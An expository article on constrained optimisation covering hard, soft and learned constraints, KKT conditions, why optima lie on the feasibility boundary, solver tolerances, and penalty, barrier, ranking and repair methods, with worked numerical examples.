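# Constraint handling in optimisation, and whether optimisers exploit the boundary of what is permitted

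## What constraints are and the four ways of enforcing them

Constrained optimisation is the search for the best choice among those that meet a set of requirements. A factory manager looks for the cheapest production plan that still fills every order, and an engineer looks for the lightest beam that will carry a given load. The quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost or weight, is the objective, and each requirement is a constraint. There are many techniques for keeping the answer within the constraints, but all of them work on the constraints as stated, which can differ from the requirements behind them. Small differences matter because the best permitted answer often lies at the edge of what the stated constraints allow.

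### The parts of a constrained problem

Kozieł and Michalewicz set out the usual notation in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*. An objective function f assigns a number to every point x of a search space, which is typically a box with lower and upper limits on each variable. Constraints are inequalities g(x) ≤ 0 or equations h(x) = 0, and the feasible region is the set of points that satisfy all of them. In numerical work, people commonly replace each equation with two inequalities, −δ ≤ h(x) ≤ δ for some small δ, so that every constraint is an inequality. The edge of the feasible region is the feasibility boundary. A constraint is active at a point where g(x) = 0, and such a point lies on the boundary.

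Minimising (x−2)² subject to x ≤ 1 has all of these parts and is simple enough to try every method on. Without the constraint, the best choice would be x = 2, where the objective is 0. Within the feasible region, the objective keeps falling as x rises to 1, so the optimum is x = 1, where the objective is 1 and the constraint is active. If the limit were x ≤ 3, the optimum would be x = 2, in the interior of the region, and the constraint would make no difference. Kozieł and Michalewicz describe active constraints at the optimum as common. The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best objective value improves as a limit loosens.

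### Hard and soft, true and learned

People divide constraints into hard and soft, but they define the terms differently. Le Digabel and Wild (2015) collected the competing definitions in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*. In the one they follow, a hard constraint allows no violation, while a soft constraint allows violation with a penalty that the modeller adds to the objective. Other writers call a constraint soft if the solution only has to satisfy it approximately, or if the search may violate it along the way as long as the final solution satisfies it.

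The first sense matters most for enforcement because it concerns the status of the requirement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) take the strict view in *Position* that a constraint must be satisfied, and that a solution violating it is inadmissible however well it scores. A soft constraint can be traded off against other quantities. A rule can be written as a hard constraint but treated as a soft one in practice. British law sets a 70 mph limit on motorways and makes no allowance for the time saved by speeding, yet 44% of cars exceeded the limit in free-flowing traffic in 2024, according to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*.

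Le Digabel and Wild also distinguish constraints by how much an optimiser can find out about the boundary. If the constraint is a budget, the optimiser can compute the size of an overspend. If a simulator only flags that toxicity has reached some level, the optimiser cannot learn what the level was or when it occurred. A hidden constraint provides even less information because it is not in the problem statement. Their example is an objective that depends on log x, which is undefined for x ≤ 0. If the modeller forgets to state x > 0, the limit shows up only when the simulation crashes. They note that some violations of hidden constraints go unnoticed.

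Hidden constraints are one example of a wider gap between the constraints written into a problem and the true constraints, which are the requirements that matter in the world, whether or not anyone can write them down. A new drug must not poison the patient and a bridge must stand for a century, but no short formula captures either requirement. Where a formula is missing, people can often fit a model to records of what worked and what failed. A model that stands in for a true constraint in this way is called a learned constraint.

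Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, describe two occasions for doing this. Sometimes no formula exists and the data are all there is. At other times the formula exists but the solver cannot handle it, so the modeller generates data from the formula and trains a simpler stand-in. Either way the optimisation problem acquires a constraint of the form f̂(x) ≤ d, where f̂ is the trained model and d a cap. The model might estimate how much of some resource a plan would consume, for instance. (It can also take the place of a term in the objective.)

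A learned constraint will be wrong somewhere, and the direction of the error is important. Suppose the true limit in the small example is x ≤ 1, or x − 1 ≤ 0, and someone who does not know this fits a model to past trials and gets x − 1.2 ≤ 0. The residual is the true constraint value minus the learned one, here (x − 1) − (x − 1.2) = 0.2. A positive residual means the learned constraint is too lenient, and a negative one means it is too strict.

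### Where each approach acts

A penalty changes the objective. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, in which the optimiser measures how far a candidate violates each constraint, adds up the violations, multiplies the sum by a penalty parameter and adds the product to the objective. In the small example, x = 2 is still available, but its objective value now includes a penalty for being 1 over the limit. The optimiser searches the whole line, and where it ends up depends on the size of the penalty.

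A learned model defines the permitted region. Strictly speaking, unlike the other three approaches, it does not enforce the constraint, so the search still needs a method for staying within the region. Fang and Serra write the trained network into the optimisation problem as a set of equations and inequalities, and an ordinary solver then treats f̂(x) ≤ d like any other constraint.

A safety filter corrects each output of another program, which may have been designed without the constraint. If the constraint is x ≤ 1 and the program proposes x = 2, the filter replaces the proposal with x = 1, the closest permitted value. Filters come mostly from the control of vehicles and robots, where the outputs are actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists three components: a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback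 policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for overriding rejected proposals. A system with momentum can satisfy a constraint now but be unable to keep satisfying it. For example, a car may be inside the edges of a race track but going too fast to stay there. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states in which the car has to remain, from a safe set, a part of the constraint set in which some sequence of controls can keep the car indefinitely.

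Constrained reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, under a cost budget. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which every step yields a reward and a cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard aim as maximising reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a budget, with later costs counting for less.

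A limit on expected cost gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on every run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature. Each step into the overheated zone incurs a high cost, and the policy must keep the expected total under a threshold. A single run may still overheat, because the threshold applies to the average over many runs.

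These approaches can be combined, since a learned constraint still has to be enforced and any of the other three can do that. An optimiser can penalise every unit by which f̂(x) exceeds its cap. A policy can train under a budget whose cost function is itself an estimate: *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers a family of methods that infer the constraints of a CMDP from data. A filter can also use a learned constraint, as in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robot control. Its filter lets an action through unchanged if the action satisfies a learned safety constraint. Otherwise the filter looks for a nearby action that does, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. The same filter runs during training and in deployment, so the policy learns to act with the filter in place, but an error in the learned constraint would affect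 both the training and the deployed robot.

### Enforcing a constraint and specifying it

Anyone who relies on a constrained system needs to know both whether the stated constraint is enforced and whether it is the right constraint, since either can fail without the other. If the stated limit is x ≤ 1 and the penalty is too weak to stop the search from settling at 1.5, enforcement has failed. If the stated limit is x ≤ 1.2 but the true limit is 1, a solver that returns exactly 1.2 has enforced the stated constraint perfectly, but the answer is still unacceptable and a better solver would not fix it.

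Software engineers have made this distinction for decades. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 formulation, in which engineers validate by asking "am I building the right product?" and verify by asking "am I building the product right?" *Intent Formalization* (2026) ranks forms of verification by coverage: tests cover finitely many inputs, run-time checks cover every execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. But even a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program has to do.

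As *claimcheck* (2026) points out, a verifier takes that specification as its input and has no access to the requirement behind it. If the requirement is to sort a list but the specification demands only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. *claimcheck* reports the same problem in its own test material. Every item labelled defective in the portion written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, still passed verification.

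Experience at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, suggests that wrong specifications are ordinary. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) sorts the discrepancies found when CERN staff verified the programs of industrial controllers. In the most common type, the program did what the engineers wanted, but the formal version of the requirement was wrong. Those errors came to light because people had written the programs with the real purpose in mind, so the program and the specification disagreed. An optimiser works from the formal statement alone, so it has nothing to compare a wrong constraint against and gives no warning.

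### Reaching a boundary and exploiting an error in it

An optimiser reaches the boundary when it ends on the edge of the feasible region because the objective improves towards that edge. It exploits a boundary error when it improves the objective by choosing a point that satisfies the enforced constraint but violates the true one.

Driving offers an example of each. A law-abiding driver in a hurry on a British motorway will drive at 70 mph, because going slower would take longer. That driver is at the boundary, and nobody has grounds for complaint. Highways Magazine reported an average car speed of 69 mph on free-flowing motorways in 2019. Half of the cars were over the limit, so the average combines drivers who kept to the limit with drivers who broke it, but it still suggests that drivers take the limit into account when choosing their speed.

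The true constraint is to keep to the speed limit everywhere, but a roadside camera enforces it only where the camera stands. Some drivers brake as they approach the camera and speed up again afterwards, which satisfies the enforced constraint and saves time by breaking the true one. The European Commission (2018) calls this the kangaroo effect and warns that the sudden changes of speed raise safety concerns of their own. Road authorities can bring the enforced constraint closer to the true one with section control, which times each car between two points. According to the meta-analysis *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, spot cameras reduced crashes by about 20%, with a smaller effect further from the camera, and section control reduced them by 30%, though the section control figure came from only four studies. Drivers can still break the limit under section control by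 speeding through the first half of the stretch and driving slowly enough through the second to keep their average within the limit.

Saying that software "exploits" a limit does not imply a motive. In the small example, the true limit is 1, and an optimiser given that limit returns 1. If the enforced limit is 1.2, the same optimiser returns 1.2 and an objective value of 0.64, which looks like an improvement on the objective value of 1 at the true limit. The optimiser follows the same procedure both times, so somebody has to compare the answer with the true constraint to tell the good answer from the bad one. Setting the limit too strictly is a milder error. With an enforced limit of 0.9, the answer is 0.9 and the objective value is 1.21, so some performance is lost but no requirement is broken.

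Not every lenient error leads to exploitation. Le Digabel and Wild minimise x₁ + x₂ with neither variable below zero, which gives the solution (0, 0). They also list other descriptions of the feasible region. One is x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. It wrongly includes some points, such as (0.5, −0.2), but these all have a worse objective value than (0, 0), so the solution does not change.

They present another description, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁x₂ ≥ 0, as giving exactly the original region, but it very nearly does so rather than exactly, because it also accepts every point on the line x₁ = 0, where the product is always 0. That includes (0, −100) and all points below it, so the objective no longer has a minimum. Points drawn at random from the plane would almost certainly all miss the line, so a check on them would find no fault, but a minimiser that found the line could follow it downwards without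 end.

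## Why the best permitted solution usually lies on the boundary

Suppose a search reaches a point in the interior of the feasible region, where every constraint holds with room to spare, and some direction still improves the objective. If the constraints vary smoothly, a short enough step in that direction breaks none of them and reaches a better permitted point, so the current point cannot be the optimum. The search can therefore finish only at an interior point where no direction improves the objective, or at a boundary point where the directions that would improve it lead out of the region.

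Few points inside the permitted region can be optimal. When minimising (x−2)², the only candidate is x = 2, and an objective that rises at a constant rate, such as total revenue at fixed prices, has none. People also tend to add constraints because they expect the unconstrained answer to be unacceptable. For example, they rarely set a budget for a project that would come in under it anyway. A search that runs out of time may still return an interior point.

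### The conditions at an optimum

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this argument into equations. William Karush derived them in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them independently in 1951. For the problem of minimising f(x) subject to constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, they attach a multiplier λᵢ to each constraint and require four things of the optimum:

- Feasibility: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i.
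- Non-negative multipliers: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
- Stationarity: ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f in each variable and points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Stationarity means the direction in which f falls fastest is a combination of directions that lead out through the constraints, so small permitted steps cannot reduce f to first order. Complementary slackness means a constraint that is not at its limit has a multiplier of zero and drops out of the stationarity equation.

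In the running example, f(x) = (x−2)² and g(x) = x − 1, so stationarity requires 2(x−2) + λ = 0. By complementary slackness, either λ = 0 or the constraint is active. If λ = 0, then x = 2, which violates the limit x ≤ 1. If the constraint is active, then x = 1 and λ = 2, which satisfies all four conditions. Under the looser limit x ≤ 3, x = 2 with λ = 0 satisfies all four conditions instead.

The example is convex, meaning roughly that the objective is bowl-shaped and the region has no dents or gaps. In a convex problem, any point that meets the conditions is a global optimum. In other problems, the conditions may also hold at points that are only locally optimal, or not optimal even locally.

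### Linear programs and their corners

A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. If it has an optimum and its feasible region has at least one corner, or vertex, then some vertex is optimal. Unless the objective is constant, it has the same non-zero slope everywhere, so no interior point can be best. From a point on a face or an edge, a search can move along it in a direction that does not worsen the objective until it meets another constraint, and repeat this until it reaches a vertex.

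A workshop earns £3 on each unit of product A and £2 on each unit of B. It has machine time for 4 units in total and can sell at most 3 units of A. The region of permitted plans has four vertices: making nothing earns £0, 3 units of A alone earn £9, 4 units of B alone earn £8, and 3 units of A with 1 of B earn £11. The last plan is the best, and it reaches both the machine-time limit and the sales limit for A. If the two products earned the same per unit, every plan on the edge where all the machine time is used would tie for best. A solver could then return a point between two vertices, but that point would still be on the boundary.

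A vertex in a problem with n variables is a point where at least n constraints hold with equality, counting simple limits such as "not below zero". A linear program with a thousand variables therefore has at least a thousand active constraints at an optimal vertex.

### The multiplier as the price of an error

Each λ in the KKT conditions is a Lagrange multiplier. If the limit in the running example is b ≤ 2, the best objective value is (2−b)². At b = 1, the multiplier is 2, which is the rate at which this value falls as the limit loosens. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower the objective by about 0.2. The actual drop is 0.19, from 1 to 0.81, because the multiplier shrinks as the limit loosens, to 1.8 at b = 1.1 and to zero at b = 2. In the workshop, machine time for a fifth unit would add £2 to the profit, and a buyer for a fourth unit of A would add £1. Economists call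 these values shadow prices.

The gain is the same 0.19 if the true limit is 1 but somebody sets it at 1.1 by mistake. For small errors, the gain is roughly the multiplier times the residual at the solution. A constraint with a multiplier of zero can usually be slightly wrong without affecting the answer, but if the multiplier is large, even a small lenient error improves the objective considerably. The multiplier does not measure the harm from exceeding the true limit. For example, exceeding a load limit by 0.1 might save the same amount of steel in two bridges but cause only one to collapse.

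In some formulations, a small constraint violation improves the objective much more. Suppose a solver minimises (x−2)² with the requirement x = 0 written as x² ≤ 0. The slope of x² is zero at x = 0 but the slope of the objective is not, so no multiplier can satisfy stationarity, and the KKT conditions fail even though x = 0 is the only permitted answer. (Textbooks exclude such cases with a regularity condition called a constraint qualification.) If the solver accepts x² ≤ 0.0001, x can rise to 0.01 and the objective falls from 4 to 3.9601, a drop about 400 times the size of the violation.

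### How common boundary optima are

*Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) describes a standard set of 24 constrained problems for comparing search algorithms and lists how many constraints are active at the best known solution to each. At least one is active in 21 of the problems. Eleven of those have equality constraints, which are active at every feasible point whatever the objective, so the other 13 problems are a fairer test. Ten of the 13 are listed as having an active constraint at the best known solution. The list seems to be wrong about one more, g19, which it gives as having none. All five of that problem's inequalities come to zero, within rounding, at the solution printed for it, which would make the corrected count 11 of 13.

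In both exceptions, the objective peaks inside the feasible region. The feasible region of g12 consists of 729 separate balls, and the objective is best at the centre of one of them. Researchers who assemble such suites want problems that are hard for constraint-handling methods, so the proportion of problems with their best solution on the boundary may be lower in everyday use.

Random sampling can fail to show that a constraint matters at the optimum. In g02, from the same collection, the best known solution lies almost exactly on the boundary of the constraint that requires the product of the 20 variables to be at least 0.75. Yet the constraints permit an estimated 99.9971% of the search space, so a thousand random points would probably include no violations.

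Some researchers have concluded that a search might as well stay on the boundary. In *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* (1996), Schoenauer and Michalewicz proposed doing this with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and produce new ones by altering and combining the better ones. The usual ways of combining two candidates on the boundary tend to produce one that is off it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is well inside it. Schoenauer and Michalewicz instead used the formula of each constraint to design operators that keep new candidates on its boundary, and illustrated the idea on two test cases.

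Kozieł and Michalewicz mention two operators of this type, sphere crossover and geometrical crossover. For the circle, an operator can average the squares of the parents' coordinates and take square roots, which gives (0.707, 0.707), another point on the circle. For a boundary where the product of the variables is 0.75, it can take the geometric means of the parents' coordinates. The parents (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 1) produce (0.866, 0.866), whose product is also 0.75.

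Operators like these need a simple formula for the boundary. In *Boundary Search for Constrained Numerical Optimization Problems*, Leguizamón and Coello Coello (2009) present a more general operator and try it in three kinds of search, including particle swarms and ant colony methods. They note that general-purpose techniques work well on many constrained problems but can have trouble reaching the boundary in some. Searching only the boundary makes sense if the boundary is in the right place, because the search spends all its effort where an error in the boundary's position matters most.

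### Small errors in the data

An interior optimum has slack in every constraint, which absorbs small errors in the constraints. A solution on the boundary has no slack in its active constraints, so if one of them is even slightly too lenient, the solution breaks the true constraint. The risk grows with the number of active constraints. Six are active at the optimum of the first problem in the 2006 suite. If each were as likely to be slightly too lenient as slightly too strict, independently of the others, the solution would satisfy all six true constraints only one time in 64.

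Small changes in a problem's data can make the original solution violate its constraints, by an amount that depends on the problem. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) measured this on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection used to test solvers. They solved each problem with a commercial solver, then treated awkward coefficients such as −8.598819 as measurements that nobody could know to seven digits. They took round numbers, simple fractions and all the coefficients of equality constraints to be exact. When they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, the original solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side in 13 of the 90 problems.

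One constraint in a problem called PILOT4 requires a sum of 28 terms to be at least 23.387405. In the worst case, changes of 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients would leave the sum short by 450% of that figure, or about 105. For changes that small to add up to 105, the absolute sizes of the terms must total roughly a million. The solution satisfied the constraint only because huge positive and negative terms almost cancelled, and the cancellation depended on digits that the modellers could not have known.

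Another of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples is an antenna made of 40 rings, where the designer chooses how strongly to weight each ring. The constraints keep the response between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and the objective is to minimise the largest response in a range of unwanted directions. The optimal design reduces the unwanted response to 0.018 if every weight is exact. When they let each weight differ from its intended value by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536 in a sample of 100 antennas, and the response in the wanted directions missed its limits by as much as 1,338.

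Protecting against such errors sometimes worsened the objective only slightly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved the fragile NETLIB problems again, requiring the constraints to hold for every value of the data within a stated range. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) had already called this result surprising in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. Protecting the antenna worsened its objective more. A design that allowed for errors had an unwanted response of 0.065 with exact weights, over three times that of the fragile design, but the response stayed below 0.066 when the weights were off by up to 0.1%. The original NETLIB solutions were therefore fragile even though nearly equally good solutions existed that were not. The solver did not favour those because nothing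 in the problem as stated rewarded a margin.

In this study the errors arose after the solver had finished, so they could not affect which point it chose. If an error is already in the constraint during the search, the solver can choose a point that has a better objective value because of that error.

### Solvers that use up their tolerance

Numerical tolerances are deliberate errors of this kind. Computers round their arithmetic, so a solver that required exact equality would reject good solutions. The 2006 suite therefore allows each equation a tolerance of 0.0001 in either direction. Problem g11 is to minimise x₁² + (x₂−1)² subject to x₂ = x₁². Substituting the equation into the objective gives x₂² − x₂ + 1, which has a minimum of exactly 0.75 at x₂ = 0.5. The best value that Liang and colleagues list is 0.7499, and at their solution x₂ exceeds x₁² by the full tolerance of 0.0001. The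 objective falls by the same amount as the error because the multiplier for this constraint is 1.

Problem g03 has a multiplier of 5. The squares of its ten variables must add up to 1, and the exact optimum is −1. But the listed best is −1.0005001, the value when the squares add up to 1.0001, which the tolerance allows. A run succeeds if it finds a feasible point within 0.0001 of the listed value. A program that satisfied the equation exactly would fail, because it could do no better than −1, which is 0.0005 away.

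Runarsson and Yao (2000) reported the same effect earlier in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*. On problem g05, their algorithm returned 5126.497, slightly lower than the optimum they give, 5126.498. They attributed the difference to replacing equations with inequalities.

Gains of this size are harmless in a benchmark, but the way people write some practical problems can magnify them. Mixed-integer programs contain variables that must be whole numbers, often a variable y that is 1 if a factory opens and 0 if it stays closed. To stop a closed factory from producing anything, modellers commonly write a big-M constraint, x ≤ My, where x is the output and M is a number larger than any plausible output. The output must then be zero when y = 0 and can be anything up to M when y = 1.

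Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, shows how the device can fail. By default, the solver counts a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If M is a million, then y = 0.0000099999 counts as zero but allows an output of 9.999. If opening the factory costs £1,000 and the plan needs 9 units, setting y to 0.000009 permits all 9 units for less than a penny. According to the manual, the solver does not explicitly search for slightly infeasible solutions, but it can still reach them because minimising the cost favours the smallest y that the constraint accepts.

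The problem also occurs in practice. In *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a thread on Gurobi's user forum, a user asked about odd results from a model with over 400,000 variables. A reply pointed out that x could reach 0.045 in that model while y still counted as zero.

A smaller M reduces the free output in proportion. If the modeller knows that output will never exceed a thousand units, setting M to 1,000 cuts the free output from 9.999 to 0.01. Tightening the tolerance also helps, but Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* warns that this often slows the solver considerably and has limited success. The page describes a setting that makes the solver try harder to avoid "solutions that exploit integrality tolerances" by looking for answers that remain nearly feasible when every integer variable takes its exact whole value. The setting makes such violations smaller and less frequent but does not always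 prevent them.

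## Penalty functions, barriers and repair

A penalty method lets the search leave the feasible region but worsens the objective by an amount that grows with the violation. A barrier method keeps the search inside the region by worsening the objective near the boundary. A repair method moves an infeasible candidate back into the region. Even when the boundary is in the right place, these methods can stop short of it or end slightly beyond it.

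### Penalties on the running example

The quadratic penalty adds the square of the violation, multiplied by a weight μ, to the objective. To minimise (x−2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the optimiser minimises (x−2)² + μ(x−1)² where x is above 1, and (x−2)² elsewhere. The minimum is at x = 1 + 1/(1+μ), which is 1.1 for μ = 9 and 1.01 for μ = 99. A larger weight brings the answer closer to 1, but it is always outside the permitted region, so textbooks call this an exterior penalty. At x = 1 the squared violation has a slope of zero while the objective is still falling at a rate of 2, so a small enough step over the limit lowers the objective by more than it raises the penalty.

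An absolute-value penalty is proportional to the violation, so its slope does not fall to zero at the boundary. With a weight of 1.5, the optimiser minimises (x−2)² + 1.5(x−1) above the limit, and the answer is x = 1.25. The penalty there is 0.375, but the objective has fallen by 0.4375, from 1 to 0.5625. Once the weight reaches 2, which is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, any step over the limit adds more penalty than it takes off the objective, and the answer is exactly 1. A penalty is called exact if some finite weight produces the constrained optimum.

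The weight is hard to choose because the multiplier is normally unknown until the problem is solved. If the weight is too low, the search accepts a violation wherever the gain exceeds the penalty. A weight that is too high does not change the answer in this example, but it sharpens the kink at the boundary. With a weight of 100, the slope jumps from −2 to 98 at x = 1, and a method whose steps are a fixed multiple of the slope will oscillate around the limit.

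For some objectives, no fixed weight is enough. Suppose the objective is −x³, again with x ≤ 1, and the quadratic penalty has a weight of 9. A local search that starts near the limit settles at about 1.27. Beyond about 4.73, the penalised objective decreases without bound because the cubic term outgrows the quadratic penalty. A wider search can therefore end with a far larger violation under the same penalty. Raising the weight moves this second point further out but does not remove it.

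### Ill-conditioning and the augmented Lagrangian

A large quadratic weight also makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Suppose the running example has a second variable, so that the objective is (x−2)² + (y−3)², with x ≤ 1 as before. Outside the limit, the penalised objective curves 1+μ times as sharply in x as in y. Each step of gradient descent moves downhill by some multiple of the slope, and that multiple must stay below 1/(1+μ) here, or the search will overshoot in x by more each time. With μ = 99, each step removes at most 2% of the remaining error in y, and reducing that error to a thousandth takes about 340 steps. With μ = 9,999 it takes about 35,000. Numerical analysts call a problem with such unequal curvature ill-conditioned.

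One remedy is to raise the penalty weight in stages, starting each stage from the previous answer. Deb (1998) gives another reason to do this in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*: a large weight can distort the objective enough to create artificial local optima, and a search that starts with that weight may get stuck in one.

The augmented Lagrangian method avoids the need for a very large weight. It keeps the quadratic term at a moderate size and adds a second term, λ(x−1), where λ is a running estimate of the multiplier. With a quadratic coefficient of 9 and λ = 0, the first answer is 1.1, as before. The method then raises λ by 18 times the violation, which is the slope of the quadratic term at that point, so λ becomes 1.8. Minimising again gives 1.01, which raises λ to 1.98, and the third answer is 1.001. A plain quadratic penalty would need a weight of 999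 to get that close. (Constrained reinforcement learning often adjusts multipliers in a similar way while a policy is training.)

### Barriers

*Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (Padhye, Mittal and Deb, 2015) describes barriers as the counterpart of penalties: they strongly worsen the objective as a solution approaches the boundary from inside. In the running example, a logarithmic barrier with a weight of 0.1 adds −0.1 ln(1−x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. The answer is then about x = 0.952, where the original objective is 1.098 instead of 1. Reducing the weight to 0.01 moves the answer to x = 0.995.

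Every point that a barrier method accepts is feasible, so stopping the search early still gives a permitted answer. But the method needs a feasible starting point, as Rahimi and colleagues note, and it becomes ill-conditioned as the barrier weight shrinks. Control barrier functions, which many safety filters use, apply a related idea to systems that change over time.

None of these methods corrects a misplaced limit. If the enforced limit is 1.2 but the true limit is 1, the quadratic penalty with a weight of 9 returns 1.28, which exceeds even the enforced limit. The barrier with a weight of 0.1 returns about 1.14, which is within the enforced limit but still exceeds the true one.

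### Penalties in evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms mostly use exterior penalties because their first generation may contain no feasible solutions. *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) describes several ways of setting the penalty, each with a drawback.

The simplest penalty method is the death penalty, which discards infeasible candidates or gives them the worst possible score. It needs no weight, but it ignores how close a candidate came to being feasible. In one of Deb's test problems, the feasible region fills about 0.7% of the search space. There is about a 70% chance that fifty random candidates will all be infeasible, in which case a death penalty would rank them equally. Rahimi and colleagues list a low success rate and a large number of evaluations among the consequences of using the death penalty.

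A static penalty keeps its weights fixed throughout the run. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello object that weights suitable for one problem are normally unsuitable for another. Some versions use a larger weight for each higher level of violation, so the user has more weights to choose.

A dynamic penalty starts with small weights, so that the search can cross infeasible areas, and increases them over the generations. The schedule can be as hard to transfer to a new problem as a fixed weight. Rahimi and colleagues add that the search sometimes converges on an infeasible solution, or on a feasible one far from the optimum.

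An adaptive penalty changes its weights based on how the run is going, such as whether the best candidate has been feasible over several generations. Because these changes respond to the current population, they may no longer be useful later in the run.

Deb showed how much a fixed penalty weight can affect results on a standard engineering problem, designing a welded beam with four dimensions to choose and five constraints to satisfy. He ran a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, from 50 starting populations. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs had found no feasible design after 40,080 evaluations, and only three had come within 10% of the best known objective value. With larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but in most cases the best one was more than 50% worse than the optimum. Deb attributed this to the first feasible design having such an advantage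 that its copies took over the population before the search could find better ones.

### Ranking candidates without a weight

A genetic algorithm often chooses parents by tournament: it picks two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Deb realised that a tournament only needs to know which candidate is better, so it can do without a combined score. He proposed three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
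- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The rules never compare the objective with the violation, so they need no penalty weight. The user still has to put the constraints on a common scale, because otherwise a constraint measured in large units would dominate the total violation.

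Deb compared the rules with an earlier method by Powell and Skolnick on a two-variable problem. That method also ranks feasible candidates ahead of infeasible ones, but it ranks infeasible candidates by their objective value plus a weighted violation. The feasible region is a thin crescent in which the lowest objective value is 13.59, compared with 0 outside it. With a weight of 1, Powell and Skolnick's method found no feasible candidate in 11 of 50 runs. The same genetic algorithm with Deb's rules found one in every run and came within 1% of the constrained optimum in 58% of runs.

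In one of the failed runs, no candidate in the initial population was feasible, and the population converged on a point with an objective value of 0.417 that violates one of the constraints by about 3.4. Adding that violation to the objective gives about 3.8, far below the constrained optimum of 13.59, so the infeasible point ranked ahead of points much nearer the crescent. From the same initial population, a run using Deb's rules found a feasible solution within 0.54% of the optimum.

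The weight of 1 made Powell and Skolnick's method easy to beat. On a second problem, Deb found that the method performed about as well as his rules when the weight was large. The main benefit of the rules is therefore that nobody has to search for a suitable weight.

Deb also returned to the welded beam, and with the rules all 50 runs eventually came within 0.1% of the best known value. But those runs used more evaluations and a different genetic algorithm, which stores each variable as a decimal number instead of a string of bits. When Deb applied the rules to the bit-string version, no run came within 50% of the best known value, so the success on the beam depended heavily on the new algorithm.

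Because any feasible candidate beats any infeasible one, the rules can discard useful candidates. In the running example, x = 0 beats x = 1.001 because it is feasible, even though its objective value is 4 and x = 1.001 is almost at the optimum. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that many algorithms using the rules converged too early and needed extra mechanisms to keep the population varied. To prevent this, Deb let feasible candidates compete only with others nearby and added random changes.

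That variety helped on Deb's second problem, which has five variables and 38 constraints. The best published solution had no active constraints, so it appeared to be an interior optimum. Deb's algorithm found a solution about 0.5% better, with five constraints active.

Other methods relax the preference for feasible candidates. Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. It compares two feasible candidates by their objective values. For any other pair, it compares objective values with a fixed probability, usually a little under one half, and constraint violations otherwise. Some infeasible candidates with good objective values therefore survive, but on balance the ranking still favours smaller violations.

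The epsilon method treats as feasible any candidate whose violation is below a threshold ε, and usually reduces ε towards zero during the run. In the running example, x = 1.08 beats x = 0.9 when ε = 0.1, but not once ε falls below 0.08. If ε stayed at 0.1, the search would converge on 1.1, just as a solver with a fixed tolerance uses its full tolerance.

Ray, Singh and colleagues (2009), in *Infeasibility Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, rank good infeasible candidates above feasible ones. Their algorithm keeps a small percentage of candidates just outside the boundary, so that the population approaches it from both sides. They report faster convergence than NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, on their test problems. The infeasible candidates left at the end cannot serve as answers if the constraint is hard, but they show how much the objective would improve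 if a limit were relaxed slightly.

### Repair and projection

Repair changes the candidate without changing the objective. Padhye and colleagues compare several ways of doing this when the constraints are upper and lower limits on each variable. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and the optimiser produces a candidate at 1.3. The simplest repair moves the candidate to the limit it exceeded, which is 1. Another replaces it with a random value between 0 and 1, and a third wraps it around to the other end of the range, so that 1.3 becomes 0.3.

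Setting the child to 1 works well if the optimum is on that limit, but it gives every such child the same value, so the population loses variety. Random replacement keeps the variety but discards information from the search about where good solutions lie. Padhye and colleagues also found that repairs biased towards particular parts of the region performed poorly.

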